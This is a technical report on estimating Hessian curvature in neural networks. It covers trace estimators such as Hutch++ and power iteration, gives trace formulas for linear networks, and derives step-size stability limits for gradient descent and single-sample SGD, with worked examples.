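In the worked spectrum, almost all the variance comes from the ten outliers. *Hutch++* (Meyer, Musco and colleagues, 2020) removes such outliers before using random probes. It first multiplies H by a set of random vectors, which turns them towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. It then computes exactly the part of the trace in the subspace spanned by the resulting vectors, using one more product with H per dimension. It estimates the rest with Hutchinson's estimator, using probes with no component in that subspace.

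For a Hessian with no negative eigenvalues, Epperly and colleagues show that Hutch++ reaches a typical relative error of ε in at most 5/ε + 7 Hessian-vector products. For a 1% error, this bound is 507 products, whereas Hutchinson's estimator needs 20,000 Gaussian probes in the worst case. The gain for a particular network depends on its Hessian's spectrum. For the spectrum in the worked example, Hutchinson's estimator needs only about 200 probes to reach 1%. Hutch++ with 21 starting vectors and one final probe uses 43 products and has a typical error of at most 0.5%, for which Hutchinson's estimator would need about 880 probes.

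Hutch++ needs a lot of memory because it must store a basis for the subspace. For a model with 3 billion parameters, 21 vectors in 32-bit precision take up about 250 gigabytes.

XTrace, a later refinement, uses every random vector both to build the subspace and to probe the remainder. To avoid bias, it leaves each vector out of the subspace when using it as a probe. In tests by Epperly and colleagues on matrices from quantum physics, XTrace was more accurate than Hutch++ when the eigenvalues fell off quickly, but all the methods did about equally well when the eigenvalues fell off slowly. *Two Variations on the XTrace Algorithm* (Hallman, 2025) found that adding the random vectors themselves to the subspace can improve XTrace considerably for some spectra, with no extra matrix-vector products. For a network with an effective rank in the hundreds, ten or twenty plain Hutchinson probes are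 usually enough.

### A shortcut for squared loss

For squared loss (with the factor of ½) and a model with one output, the Gauss–Newton matrix G is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the output gradient on example i. The diagonal entries of gᵢgᵢᵀ are the squares of the entries of gᵢ, so

tr(G) = (1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ‖².

At an interpolating minimum, where H = G, the trace is the mean squared length of the output gradients. Computing it takes one gradient per example and no random probes, and averaging over a random sample of examples gives an estimate. If the network has several outputs, their squared gradient lengths are summed for each example. Away from an interpolating minimum, this calculation omits the trace of the residual term.

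The shortcut averages the squared lengths of the output gradients gᵢ, which are easy to confuse with the loss gradients. The loss gradient on example i is the residual times gᵢ, which goes to zero as the model fits the example, so using it would give a trace near zero at the minima where the shortcut applies. Averaging the gradients before squaring also gives too small a number. For two examples with output gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3), the mean squared length is 9, but the squared length of the mean is 4.5.

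With a small sample, the same gradients also give the largest eigenvalue of the sample's G, because the n × n matrix with entries gᵢᵀgⱼ/n has the same non-zero eigenvalues as G. A laptop can compute all of them for a thousand examples.

### Measuring λmax with the same products

Power iteration estimates λmax by repeatedly multiplying a random vector v by H and rescaling it to length 1. Each multiplication stretches v most along the sharpest direction, the eigenvector for λmax, so v turns towards that eigenvector and vᵀHv approaches λmax. In the worked spectrum, five multiplications of a vector with equal weight on every eigenvector give an estimate of 99.3 for a true value of 100. Five Gaussian probes would leave an error of 6% in the trace estimate.

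Power iteration can underestimate λmax if it stops too early, because vᵀHv never exceeds λmax. Step sizes that are too large may then look safe. The iteration also converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. In that case, adding its absolute value to every eigenvalue, running the iteration again, and subtracting the same amount from the result gives λmax.

The Lanczos algorithm avoids the second problem and reduces the first. It combines the vectors from all the products instead of keeping only the last one, and it estimates both ends of the spectrum. In exact arithmetic, its estimate of λmax is at least as good as that of power iteration from the same starting vector. Rounding errors can produce spurious copies of eigenvalues, but repeatedly reorthogonalizing the vectors can prevent this. Averaging over several random starting vectors gives an estimate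 of the whole spectrum. PyHessian includes this method, power iteration and Hutchinson's estimator.

These methods now work on very large models. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) estimated leading eigenvalues of a 70-billion-parameter language model on one machine with eight GPUs. Granziol and Juarev's later method was four times as fast on a 32-billion-parameter model, and in two smaller models the Lanczos algorithm added less than 2% to the time spent computing Hessian-vector products.

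Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, track λmax during training by starting power iteration from the eigenvector found at the previous training step. In a four-layer transformer small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian, that eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians per step. Five Hessian-vector products starting from it gave a smaller error than twenty starting from a random vector. They then used five products per step to track transformers with 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The accuracy at those sizes is less certain, because they could check it against exact values only in the small model, and their theory assumes a clear gap between the two largest eigenvalues. Each product also takes as much compute as two to five gradients, so measuring on the full training batch at every step would take more compute than the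 training itself.

When Hessian–vector products can be computed, λmax is the better quantity to estimate for judging full-batch gradient descent. The trace is useful when theory gives a formula for it but not for λmax, when the squared-loss shortcut applies, or when the trace itself matters, as it does for small-batch SGD. Often, a single Lanczos run can provide both estimates. If it starts from a random unit vector q, its first product gives qᵀHq, and multiplying this by the number of parameters gives an unbiased estimate of the trace.

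### Errors that spoil a reading

The Hessian of a random subset of the training data has the right trace on average, but its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is too high on average, because the sharpest direction of a small sample partly reflects which examples it contains. This makes the effective rank look too low. Using more probes on the same subset only gives a more precise estimate of that subset's trace. If a second subset gives a trace several standard errors away, the subsets are too small. Drawing a fresh subset for each probe makes the standard error include noise from both the probes and the choice of examples. Granziol and Juarev found that using 30 times as much data barely changed the Hessian spectrum of a language model with 160 million parameters, so about a thousand sequences may be enough in some cases.

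Omitting the factor of ½ from the squared-error loss, as PyTorch's standard version does, doubles every eigenvalue. This matters only if the measured loss differs from the training loss, and the mismatch can be detected by comparing their gradients, since one will be twice the other. Weight decay can cause a larger discrepancy, because a penalty of (α/2)‖θ‖² adds α to every eigenvalue. In the worked spectrum, α = 0.01 would add 0.01 to λmax but 1,000 to the trace.

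Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations using the mean and variance of the current mini-batch. The loss on one example therefore depends on the other examples in the batch, so the Hessian is no longer an average of per-sample Hessians. In evaluation mode the layer uses stored averages, so the Hessian is well defined but belongs to a different function from the one used in training. A trace estimate that changes with the batch size, the order of the data or the mode is a sign of this problem. To judge a training run, it is best to measure the trace in training mode at the run's batch size.

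Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each pass, so two Hessian-vector products with the same vector give different answers. Finite differences greatly amplify this noise if the two gradients use different random choices, because the formula divides their difference by 2ε. When ε = 0.001, this multiplies the noise by 500. Using evaluation mode or a fixed random seed solves the problem. *Linear operators*, a documentation page for the software package curvlinops, warns about both dropout and batch normalisation, and the package checks by default that repeated passes agree.

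Low precision adds rounding noise. *Numerical stability*, a third hessian_eigenthings guide, puts this noise at around 1% per product in the 16-bit format bfloat16 and recommends 64-bit precision for validation. With finite differences, too small an ε amplifies rounding errors, and too large an ε reaches into regions with different curvature. Granziol and Juarev's formula suggests an ε between 0.001 and 0.01 in 32-bit precision, but in their experiments the outliers were clear only between 0.0001 and 0.001 and had disappeared at 0.01. Trying several values and looking for a range where the result stays constant is therefore safer. These values of ε are for vectors of length 1. A random-sign probe for 160 million parameters has a length of about 12,600, so it needs rescaling first.

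The trace is more sensitive to such errors than λmax is. The average curvature along a random direction is the mean eigenvalue, which is only 0.0002 in the smaller AdamW model, where λmax is 10.61. An error in the product that is negligible relative to λmax can therefore dominate the trace estimate unless it averages out over the probes.

ReLU units, which output max(0, x), have a kink where the slope jumps. Automatic differentiation treats the second derivative of a ReLU as zero everywhere, so it misses any curvature that comes from crossing a kink. For example, the loss |w| = max(0, w) + max(0, −w) has a measured Hessian of 0, which suggests that every step size is stable, but gradient descent with a fixed step size generally ends up oscillating across the minimum forever. Finite differences detect a kink if it lies between the two evaluation points, but the result depends on ε. For |w|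 at w = 0, the formula gives 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. If automatic differentiation and finite differences disagree, and no range of ε gives a steady estimate, kinks are a likely cause.

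## Deriving the trace by hand in linear networks

Unlike random probes, which measure the trace of one network at one moment, a formula gives the trace for every setting of the weights. Theorists can use it to work out how width, initialisation or noisy data affect the trace. They often use the trace because it has a simple formula in many models where λmax has none. Linear networks, which only multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, are simple enough for comparing the trace with λmax.

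### One weight per layer

The smallest example has two parameters, u and w. The model multiplies an input of 1 by w and then by u, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(uw − 1)². Every point with uw = 1 is a minimum, so the minima form a curve.

The second derivative of the loss is w² with respect to u and u² with respect to w, so the trace of the Hessian is u² + w². The mixed derivative is 2uw − 1. At a minimum, uw = 1, so the mixed derivative is 1 and the determinant, u²w² − 1, is zero. One eigenvalue is therefore zero, corresponding to the flat direction along the curve of minima, and the other equals the trace. So λmax = u² + w² at every minimum, and the trace condition is exact.

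The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both minima and give the same model. At (1, 1) the trace is 2, so gradient descent is stable up to η = 1. At (10, 0.1) the trace is 100.01, so the limit is about 0.02. With η = 0.5, one step removes the error near (1, 1), but near (10, 0.1) it multiplies the error by −49.

### Rescaling the layers

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this kind of rescaling to make a well-known objection to sharpness measures. Their argument covers ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

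Multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α changes the Hessian. Entries for two weights in the first layer are divided by α², those for two weights in the second are multiplied by α², and mixed entries stay the same. At a minimum where the Hessian is not zero, at least one diagonal entry is positive, so a suitable α can make both λmax and the trace arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues showed that in deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

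The argument is against the idea that flat minima generalise better, that is, give better predictions on new data. Two settings of the weights that define the same function must generalise equally well, so a number that differs between them cannot by itself explain generalisation. This is a strong objection to using the trace to explain generalisation.

It does not apply to stability, because gradient descent updates the weights, and the same step size works at (1, 1) and fails at (10, 0.1). A stability measure that gave both points the same value would be wrong about at least one of them. Dinh and colleagues themselves mention that other researchers have improved optimisation by moving to equivalent weights with better-behaved curvature.

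The two points are equivalent for training only if the step sizes change too. If we multiply the step size for u by 100 and divide the one for w by 100, training near (10, 0.1) becomes an exact copy of training near (1, 1). A trace is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of weights and parameterization, and does not carry over to a rescaled network, even one with identical outputs.

How far rescaling can lower the trace depends on the architecture. In the two-parameter model, u² + w² is at least 2 everywhere on the curve of minima. In weight normalisation, which writes a weight vector as a length times a direction v/‖v‖, doubling v leaves the model unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to v by four. Repeated doubling therefore brings that curvature arbitrarily close to zero.

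### The two-layer formula

Ziyin and colleagues, whose case for the trace this report quoted in its first section, studied a two-layer linear network with the loss

‖UWx − y‖²

averaged over the data. Here x has d_x entries and y has d_y. The matrix W maps the input to the hidden layer, and U maps the hidden layer to the output. This loss lacks the usual factor of ½, which matters below.

The trace only needs the second derivative with respect to each weight separately. The output is linear in any single weight when the others are fixed, so the second derivative of the squared error is twice the squared length of the output's derivative. The sum over all the weights has two parts:

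1. The derivative of the output with respect to a weight in U is the value of one hidden unit, in one output. Squaring and summing over the hidden units gives ‖Wx‖², and there are d_y outputs, so U contributes 2d_y‖Wx‖².
2. The derivative with respect to a weight in W is one column of U times one entry of x. Squaring and summing gives ‖U‖F²‖x‖², so W contributes 2‖U‖F²‖x‖².

Averaging over the data gives

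tr(H) = 2 · (d_y · E‖Wx‖² + ‖U‖F² · E‖x‖²).

Ziyin and colleagues' formula is missing a factor of 2, which they drop in their proof when differentiating the squared error. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expression for a loss with the factor ½, for which it is correct. The two-parameter model confirms the factor of 2, since doubling its loss to (uw − 1)² doubles its trace to 2(u² + w²).

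Combining the printed formula with the printed loss would make the trace condition allow step sizes up to twice the correct limit. For (uw − 1)² at the point (1, 1), it would allow η up to 1, although gradient descent is unstable above 0.5. The printed formula also leaves out weight decay, which adds 2γ per weight to the trace for the paper's penalty of strength γ.

The trace formula holds everywhere, not only at minima, because the residual term of the Hessian has only zeros on its diagonal in this model. At the end of this section, we consider whether the trace is also an upper bound on λmax away from a minimum.

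### Why λmax is harder

At a minimum of the two-layer loss, the Hessian is the sum of a matrix that depends on U and one that depends on W. Its trace is the sum of their traces. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the sum of their largest eigenvalues only if the two matrices share a top eigenvector, which generally depends on how U, W and the data are aligned. Xu and colleagues can compute λmax for their deeper linear networks, but they omit the general formula because it is too complicated and give simple ones only for special cases.

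White data, meaning uncorrelated inputs that each have mean 0 and variance 1, is such a case. The alignment problem disappears, and for the loss without the ½ the largest eigenvalue at a minimum is

λmax = 2 · (s(U)² + s(W)²)

where s is the largest singular value of a matrix, the most by which it can stretch any vector. The trace for the same network is 2(d_y‖W‖F² + d_x‖U‖F²). It adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies them by the number of outputs or inputs, whereas λmax depends only on the greatest stretch in each layer.

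### Testing the trace on an autoencoder

Ziyin and colleagues illustrate their trace formula with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Suppose the data are white, the network has d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs, and both weight matrices are the identity. Each matrix then has a largest singular value of 1 and a squared Frobenius norm of d, so λmax is 4 for any d and the trace is 4d².

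The trace therefore overstates λmax by a factor of d², which is as bad as it can be for a Hessian of this rank. The network has to get all d² entries of the product UW right, and the loss curves equally sharply with respect to each of them. The Hessian has d² eigenvalues of 4, and the other d² are zero. With 100 inputs, gradient descent is stable up to η = 0.5, but the trace condition only guarantees stability up to 0.00005. (Single-sample SGD has a lower limit than gradient descent here, which the next section derives.)

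If the trace were always too large by the same factor, it would still measure relative stability well. Comparing rescaled networks shows when the factor is constant. The three networks below have 100 inputs and compute the same function. In the second, all of U is ten times larger than in the first, and all of W is ten times smaller. In the third, only the weights into and out of one hidden unit are rescaled this way.

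| Network | λmax | tr(H) | True limit on η | Limit from the trace condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity weights | 4 | 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Whole layers rescaled | 200.02 | 2,000,200 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| One hidden unit rescaled | 202 | 59,602 | 0.0099 | 0.00003 |

Rescaling whole layers multiplies both the trace and λmax by 50, so the trace tracks λmax perfectly. Rescaling one hidden unit also lowers the true limit about 50-fold, but it raises the trace by only 49%. The two rescaled networks therefore have almost the same limit, but their traces differ by a factor of 34. Knowing the formula for the trace doesn't fix this, because the change in one unit's contribution is small compared with the total from the other 99.

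### How gradient noise changes the trace

A network can have many equally good minima with different traces. Ziyin and colleagues found that the noise in SGD gradients determines the final trace by pushing the weights along directions in which the loss stays constant.

The two-parameter model shows how this works. Let C = u² − w² measure the imbalance between the layers. For a model with output uwx and the loss ½(uwx − y)², let q be the average over the mini-batch of the residual times the input. The gradient is then qw for u and qu for w. Substituting these into one update gives

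Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − η²q²).

The terms proportional to η cancel because the gradient is perpendicular to the direction of constant loss. This leaves only the squared length of the step, which is larger for the smaller of the two weights. Each update therefore makes the layers slightly more balanced.

In full-batch gradient descent, q goes to zero as training converges, so the imbalance stops shrinking. With SGD and noisy labels, q keeps fluctuating and the weights keep moving along the curve of minima. They drift from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), and the trace falls from about 100 towards 2.

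The drift can be very slow. With η = 0.01, an input of 1 and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, C shrinks by one or two millionths of its value per step, so halving it takes hundreds of thousands of steps. The drift stops at an interpolating minimum, because every residual is zero there.

Weights that feed into a normalisation layer are a related case. Scaling them does not change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector and every step makes the vector longer. Ziyin and colleagues show that, without weight decay, SGD noise increases the length throughout training. The curvature with respect to these weights is inversely proportional to the square of their length, so here too the noise makes a larger step size stable.

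In the two-layer network, the drift stops when the gradient noise in U balances the noise in W, and where this happens depends on the data. If the inputs and the label noise are each equally strong in every direction, and the network has as many outputs as inputs, the two layers end up with equal norms. In an experiment with 30 inputs, 40 hidden units and 30 outputs, SGD reached the predicted balance. Gradient descent from the same starting weights ended more than ten times further from it, because it largely keeps the imbalance from initialisation.

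Whether the trace rises or falls during training therefore depends partly on where it starts. Ziyin and colleagues compare two standard choices for the variance of the random initial weights. For an autoencoder with white data, d inputs and a hidden layer of width m ≥ d, the trace ends at 4d² under SGD.

- With Xavier initialisation, which gives every weight here a variance of 2/(m + d), the trace starts at 2m/(m + d) times its final value. It starts and ends at the same value if m = d, and falls by less than half if the hidden layer is wider.
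- With Kaiming initialisation, it starts at (m + d)/2d times its final value. It falls unless m = d, and with a hidden layer nine times as wide as the input it falls by a factor of five.

(Both figures use the usual variances, which differ from those in the paper. For Xavier initialisation, Ziyin and colleagues use 1/(m + d), half the value that Xu and colleagues use. The trace then starts at m/(m + d) times its final value and rises during training. For Kaiming initialisation, they give the weights in U a variance of 1, but the usual value of 1/m is the one that fits their conclusion that the trace stays level only when the widths are equal.)

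### The warm-up experiment

Many training runs begin with a warm-up, a period with a small step size, before moving to a larger one. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that gradient noise helps explain why warm-up works. If the noise lowers the trace during this period, training can then be stable at a step size that would have been unstable at the start.

They tested this on a rank-1 matrix factorisation problem with Kaiming initialisation. SGD diverged when they used η = 0.008 from the first step, but remained stable when they used η = 0.001 for the first 5,000 iterations and then raised it to 0.008. The trace fell during the run. With Xavier initialisation, the trace started lower and rose slightly, and SGD reached the same final trace from both starting points.

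This is good evidence that the trace can fall as a network becomes stable at larger step sizes, but much weaker evidence for the trace condition. The paper does not compare η·tr(H) with 2 at the point of divergence, and it doesn't give the problem's dimensions, so readers cannot check what the limits are.

The experiment may also be unable to separate the trace from λmax. In a network with one hidden unit, n inputs, n outputs and white data, the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix is exactly n times its largest eigenvalue, so the two must fall together. Warm-up could also have helped by shrinking the initial error before the large steps began. Running gradient descent from the same starting point with the same warm-up would test this, because gradient noise would barely reduce its trace.

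### Does SGD prefer flat minima?

In the two-parameter model, noise always moves the weights towards the flattest minimum. With more than one output, it can do the opposite. Xu and colleagues worked out when this happens for linear networks of any depth, trained on labels that a linear function generates with added noise. (They use the word "sharpness" for the trace.)

Xu and colleagues start from an existing result that SGD with a small step size η approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the expected squared length of the mini-batch gradient. SGD should then favour the minimum of the loss where the gradients fluctuate least. They solved for this minimum exactly and found that its Hessian trace is the same whatever the initial weights.

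The fluctuation and the trace are both sums of squared gradients of the network's outputs, but the fluctuation gives more weight to outputs with noisier labels. If the noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between them, the two are proportional, and SGD finds the minimum with the smallest trace. Otherwise, it finds a minimum with a larger trace but less fluctuation. Earlier theories in which label noise leads to flat minima assumed a single output, so the noise could not differ between outputs.

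For example, consider a two-layer network that has to reproduce two white inputs, with the loss halved as usual. Label noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first output and σ in the second. The formulas of Xu and colleagues give these values at the minimum that SGD favours:

| σ | tr(H) | λmax | tr(H)/λmax | Gradient descent limit on η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
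| 100 | 145.7 | 72.1 | 2.0 | 0.028 |

A minimum with a trace of 8 exists in all three cases, but SGD leaves it when the noise is unequal. Most of the increase in the trace comes from the hidden unit that serves the quieter output. That unit also connects to the noisy output, whose errors cause large fluctuations in the unit's outgoing weights. The fluctuations are proportional to the unit's activity, so SGD reduces them by shrinking the incoming weights, and the weight to the quieter output has to grow to compensate. At σ = 10, the square of that outgoing weight is about 7.1 and the square of the incoming weight is 0.14.

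Between σ = 1 and σ = 100 in this example, the trace grows 18-fold and λmax grows 36-fold, so the trace gets the direction of the change right but understates its size. Xu and colleagues defend the trace as a proxy by noting that λmax must lie between the trace divided by the number of parameters and the trace itself. For a fixed network, λmax must therefore go to infinity if the trace does, but these bounds, like the rank bound in an earlier section, are too loose to help with moderate changes.

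Their experiments suggest that unequal label noise matters outside linear networks too. It led to a larger trace in small ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers, with both squared and cross-entropy loss. In the linear case, the trace stopped rising when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which supports their claim that gradient noise was the cause. They also measured λmax in some of these networks, including a transformer, and it rose with the trace.

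The theory only covers small step sizes and assumes that training is already stable. For a fixed step size, the minimum with the least fluctuation may be too sharp for SGD to stay at, and the theory then does not predict where SGD ends up. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, saying that the theory cannot explain the edge of stability. In their model, SGD favours small gradient fluctuations rather than flatness or sharpness itself, and the label noise determines how this affects the trace.

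### Following a whole training run

Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, used the trace to follow a network throughout training. They trained a two-layer linear network with one output on a single example, using gradient descent and squared loss. With one example and one output, the Gauss–Newton matrix has rank one, so the trace equals λmax at every minimum. These minima are stable when η·tr(H) is below 2.

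The trace makes this model unusually easy to analyse. Let f be the output, r the residual and T the trace. In the simplest version, with one hidden unit and an input of 1, the updates are

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ(1 − ηTₜ + η²rₜfₜ)

Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ − 4ηrₜfₜ + η²rₜ²Tₜ.

Since f is r plus the target, these two equations describe the entire training run without referring to individual weights. Wider networks obey the same equations with different constants. The equations explain why curvature often increases during training. While the output is positive but below a positive target, rf is negative, and the second term raises the trace.

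Kalra and colleagues chose the trace because λmax is harder to analyse, and they checked this choice by also computing λmax. The two showed the same patterns except in a network with 512 hidden units and a large step size, where λmax rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell, but the trace did not spike. Runs with this spike are called catapults because the loss also jumps before training settles in a flatter region.

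The residual term probably explains the difference. It contributes nothing to the trace in this model, but it can raise λmax when the output overshoots the target. In the two-parameter example with a target of 1, the output at (2, 2) is 4. The Hessian there has diagonal entries of 4 and off-diagonal entries of 7, so its eigenvalues are 11 and −3, and the trace of 8 is no longer an upper bound on λmax.

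In the simplest version of the model, the curvature along the gradient of the output is T + 2rf/T, which gives 8 + 24/8 = 11 at (2, 2). During a catapult the output far overshoots the target, so rf becomes large and positive, and λmax rises above the trace. Because rf also appears with a minus sign in the equation for the next trace, the trace can fall just as λmax spikes. Someone tracking only the trace would then conclude that training is becoming more stable when the curvature is most likely to destabilize it.

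## Judging single-sample SGD from the trace

When SGD uses one example per step, the trace limits the step size directly, because it measures how far a typical example moves the parameters. For full-batch gradient descent, the trace matters only because it bounds λmax.

### Deriving the limit

For a single-output model with squared loss (with the factor of ½), the per-sample Hessian at an interpolating minimum is H_i = gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is, as before, the gradient of the model's output on example i. The only non-zero eigenvalue of H_i is ‖gᵢ‖², which is therefore both its trace and its Frobenius norm. Averaging the traces over examples gives tr(H) = mean(‖gᵢ‖²).

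When SGD draws example i, the linearised update is

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − η(gᵢᵀδₜ)gᵢ

and the squared distance from the minimum becomes

‖δₜ₊₁‖² = ‖δₜ‖² − 2η(gᵢᵀδₜ)² + η²‖gᵢ‖²(gᵢᵀδₜ)².

The middle term is progress towards the minimum and the last term is overshoot. Suppose the starting error is random, with independent components of mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (gᵢᵀδ)² is then ‖gᵢ‖², so one step changes the expected squared distance by

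−2η·tr(H) + η²·mean(‖gᵢ‖⁴).

The expected squared distance therefore grows if η is above 2·tr(H)/mean(‖gᵢ‖⁴).

Growth in one step does not usually prove that growth will continue, but here it does. Each step of SGD applies a symmetric linear map to the matrix of second moments, E[δδᵀ], which starts as the identity matrix. If every eigenvalue of the map were at most 1, the expected squared distance could not grow from that start, so growth means that some eigenvalue is above 1. Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that the largest eigenvalue always belongs to a matrix that can occur as a matrix of second moments, so the expected squared error then grows without limit. Since ‖gᵢ‖⁴ = ‖H_i‖F², mean-square stability requires

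η ≤ 2·tr(H) / mean(‖H_i‖F²).

In the one-parameter example with curvatures 1 and 3, this gives 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, which is the exact limit found earlier.

The mean of the squares of some numbers is never less than the square of their mean, so mean(‖gᵢ‖⁴) is at least tr(H)². Substituting this gives

η ≤ 2/tr(H), or tr(H) ≤ 2/η.

This trace condition is sufficient but not necessary for gradient descent to be stable, whereas for single-sample SGD it is necessary but not sufficient. Since gradient descent is stable up to 2/λmax, the largest stable step size for single-sample SGD is smaller by at least a factor of tr(H)/λmax, the effective rank.

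### Where the bound comes from

Défossez and Bach proved the bound of 2/tr(H) for linear regression in *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014). Wu and Su derived it for networks from the linearised update and used it to study which minima SGD can reach. Their proof gives a family of inequalities, one for each way of weighting the eigenvalues of H. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the strictest of these is the one with equal weights, which is the trace bound, so the family is no stronger than the trace bound, although Wu and Su remark that it is. A stricter test has to keep the fourth powers of the gradient lengths.

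Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, earlier proved a much looser bound, tr(H) ≤ 2p/η, where p is the number of parameters. They showed that stability of the mean keeps each diagonal entry of H to at most 2/η, then summed the p entries. This bound already follows from the gradient descent limit, because no diagonal entry of H can exceed λmax. Their second-moment result goes further, limiting the mean fourth power of each component of gᵢ to 4/η² when each step uses one example. The derivation above gives the same limit for the whole gradient, since mean(‖gᵢ‖⁴) ≤ 2·tr(H)/η ≤ 4/η².

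### When the trace condition is exact

Single-sample SGD is stable for step sizes up to at least 2/max(‖gᵢ‖²). Drawing example i multiplies the error along gᵢ by 1 − η‖gᵢ‖² and leaves the rest of the error unchanged. If η‖gᵢ‖² is at most 2 for every example, no step can increase the error, whatever the order of the draws.

If all the output gradients have the same length, the largest ‖gᵢ‖² equals the mean, which is tr(H). The safe step size then equals the upper bound, so the limit is exactly 2/tr(H) and depends on the eigenvalues of H only through their sum.

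Défossez and Bach showed how to reach the step-size limit 2/tr(H) when the gradients differ in length. Their method draws example i with probability proportional to ‖gᵢ‖² and multiplies its loss by tr(H)/‖gᵢ‖². The average update stays the same, so H does too. Each draw multiplies the error along the chosen gradient by 1 − η·tr(H), which gives the limit 2/tr(H), and they proved that no other sampling scheme allows a larger one. In linear regression the gradient lengths are fixed, but in a network they change during training, so the sampling probabilities would need updating.

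### Gaussian gradients and the LMS algorithm

Signal-processing engineers met the same problem in the least-mean-squares (LMS) algorithm, which trains a linear filter to predict a desired signal from a vector of inputs. LMS changes the filter's weights after each sample arrives, in proportion to the prediction error. This is single-sample SGD on a linear model, and the output gradient is the input vector. Early analyses required only the average weights to converge, which gives the gradient descent step-size limit of 2/λmax, but users found that they needed considerably smaller steps. A limit based on the trace is convenient because tr(H) is the average total power of the input, which is easy to measure.

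The exact limit is known for Gaussian inputs with mean zero. Foley and Boland (1988), in *A Note on the Convergence Analysis of LMS Adaptive Filters with Gaussian Data*, credit it to Horowitz and Senne, with later support from Feuer and Weinstein, and give a proof that avoids their unwieldy equations. The result assumes that successive inputs are independent, which is doubtful for a filter whose inputs overlap in time but true for SGD that draws each example independently.

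Let sⱼ be the expected squared error along the j-th eigenvector of H. With Gaussian output gradients, one step changes it to

(1 − 2ηλⱼ + 2η²λⱼ²)sⱼ + η²λⱼ Σₖ λₖsₖ.

The trace matters because of the last term. An error along any eigenvector adds noise along all the others, so many small eigenvalues can together make SGD unstable even if none of them would alone.

At the stability limit, the errors can stay constant from step to step. Setting the expression equal to sⱼ gives sⱼ = ηS/(2 − 2ηλⱼ), where S = Σₖ λₖsₖ. Multiplying by λⱼ, adding over j and dividing by S shows that the limit is where

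Σⱼ ηλⱼ/(2 − 2ηλⱼ) = 1.

SGD is stable when this sum and every ηλⱼ are less than 1. The condition on ηλⱼ is needed because larger values make terms negative. For example, a single eigenvalue with ηλ = 2 would give a sum of −1, although SGD is unstable.

The trace alone fixes this limit to within a factor of three:

- Each term is at least ηλⱼ/2, so the sum is at least η·tr(H)/2. Stability is impossible if η·tr(H) is 2 or more.
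- For a given trace, the sum is largest when one eigenvalue makes up the whole trace. In that case the limit is η·tr(H) = 2/3, so SGD is always stable if η·tr(H) is below 2/3.

These bounds hold in any number of dimensions. Knowing the effective rank r narrows the range, because every ηλⱼ is at most η·tr(H)/r. Substituting this limit into the sum shows that SGD is stable if η·tr(H) is below 2r/(r + 2), which is 1.67 for an effective rank of 10 and 1.96 for an effective rank of 100.

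For the worked spectrum from the section on gradient descent, the trace condition allows step sizes up to 0.00152. This was 13 times too strict for gradient descent, but if the output gradients are Gaussian, the exact limit for single-sample SGD is 0.00149, only 2% lower.

### A rare example with a long gradient

Without the Gaussian assumption, the trace condition can allow step sizes that are far too large. Suppose a model has 1,000 training examples with orthogonal output gradients gᵢ, where ‖gᵢ‖² is 1 for 999 of them and 1,000 for the last. Each eigenvalue of H is one of these squared norms divided by 1,000, so λmax is 1 and the trace is 1.999. Gradient descent is stable up to η = 2, and the trace condition allows step sizes up to about 1.

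SGD diverges when η is above 0.002. About once in 1,000 steps, SGD draws the example with the long gradient, and at η = 0.01 this multiplies the error along that gradient by 1 − 10 = −9. The other steps leave this error unchanged because their gradients are orthogonal to the long one. The mean signed error over all possible runs still shrinks by 1% per step, as in gradient descent.

A run like this can look stable for a long time. SGD has a 61% chance of not drawing the long example in the first 500 steps, and until it does, the loss on the other examples falls steadily. The trace can also look normal if it is estimated from a subsample. A random sample of 100 examples has a 90% chance of missing the long one. The estimated trace is then 1 instead of 1.999, and all the gradients seem to have the same length.

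This problem occurred in Défossez and Bach's experiments on 107,355 records of whether people clicked on a particular advertisement, which happened 0.03% of the time. Giving the clicks and the non-clicks equal total weight in the loss made the gradients of the few clicks very long, and the largest stable step size fell tenfold. Drawing examples with probability proportional to ‖gᵢ‖² reversed almost all of this drop. In the case of 1,000 orthogonal gradients, the same method would draw the example with the long gradient about half the time and raise the step size limit from 0.002 to about 1.

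Three quantities that anyone can compute from individual gradients help detect long ones:

- **The fourth-power condition.** Here 2·tr(H)/mean(‖gᵢ‖⁴) is 0.004, which is twice the true limit but 250 times lower than the trace condition allows.
- **The longest gradient.** SGD is certainly stable up to 2/max(‖gᵢ‖²), which is 0.002 here.
- **Curvature along the sharpest direction.** Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that η can be at most 2λmax/mean((vᵀH_iv)²), where v is the top eigenvector of H, scaled to length 1. This also gives 0.002.

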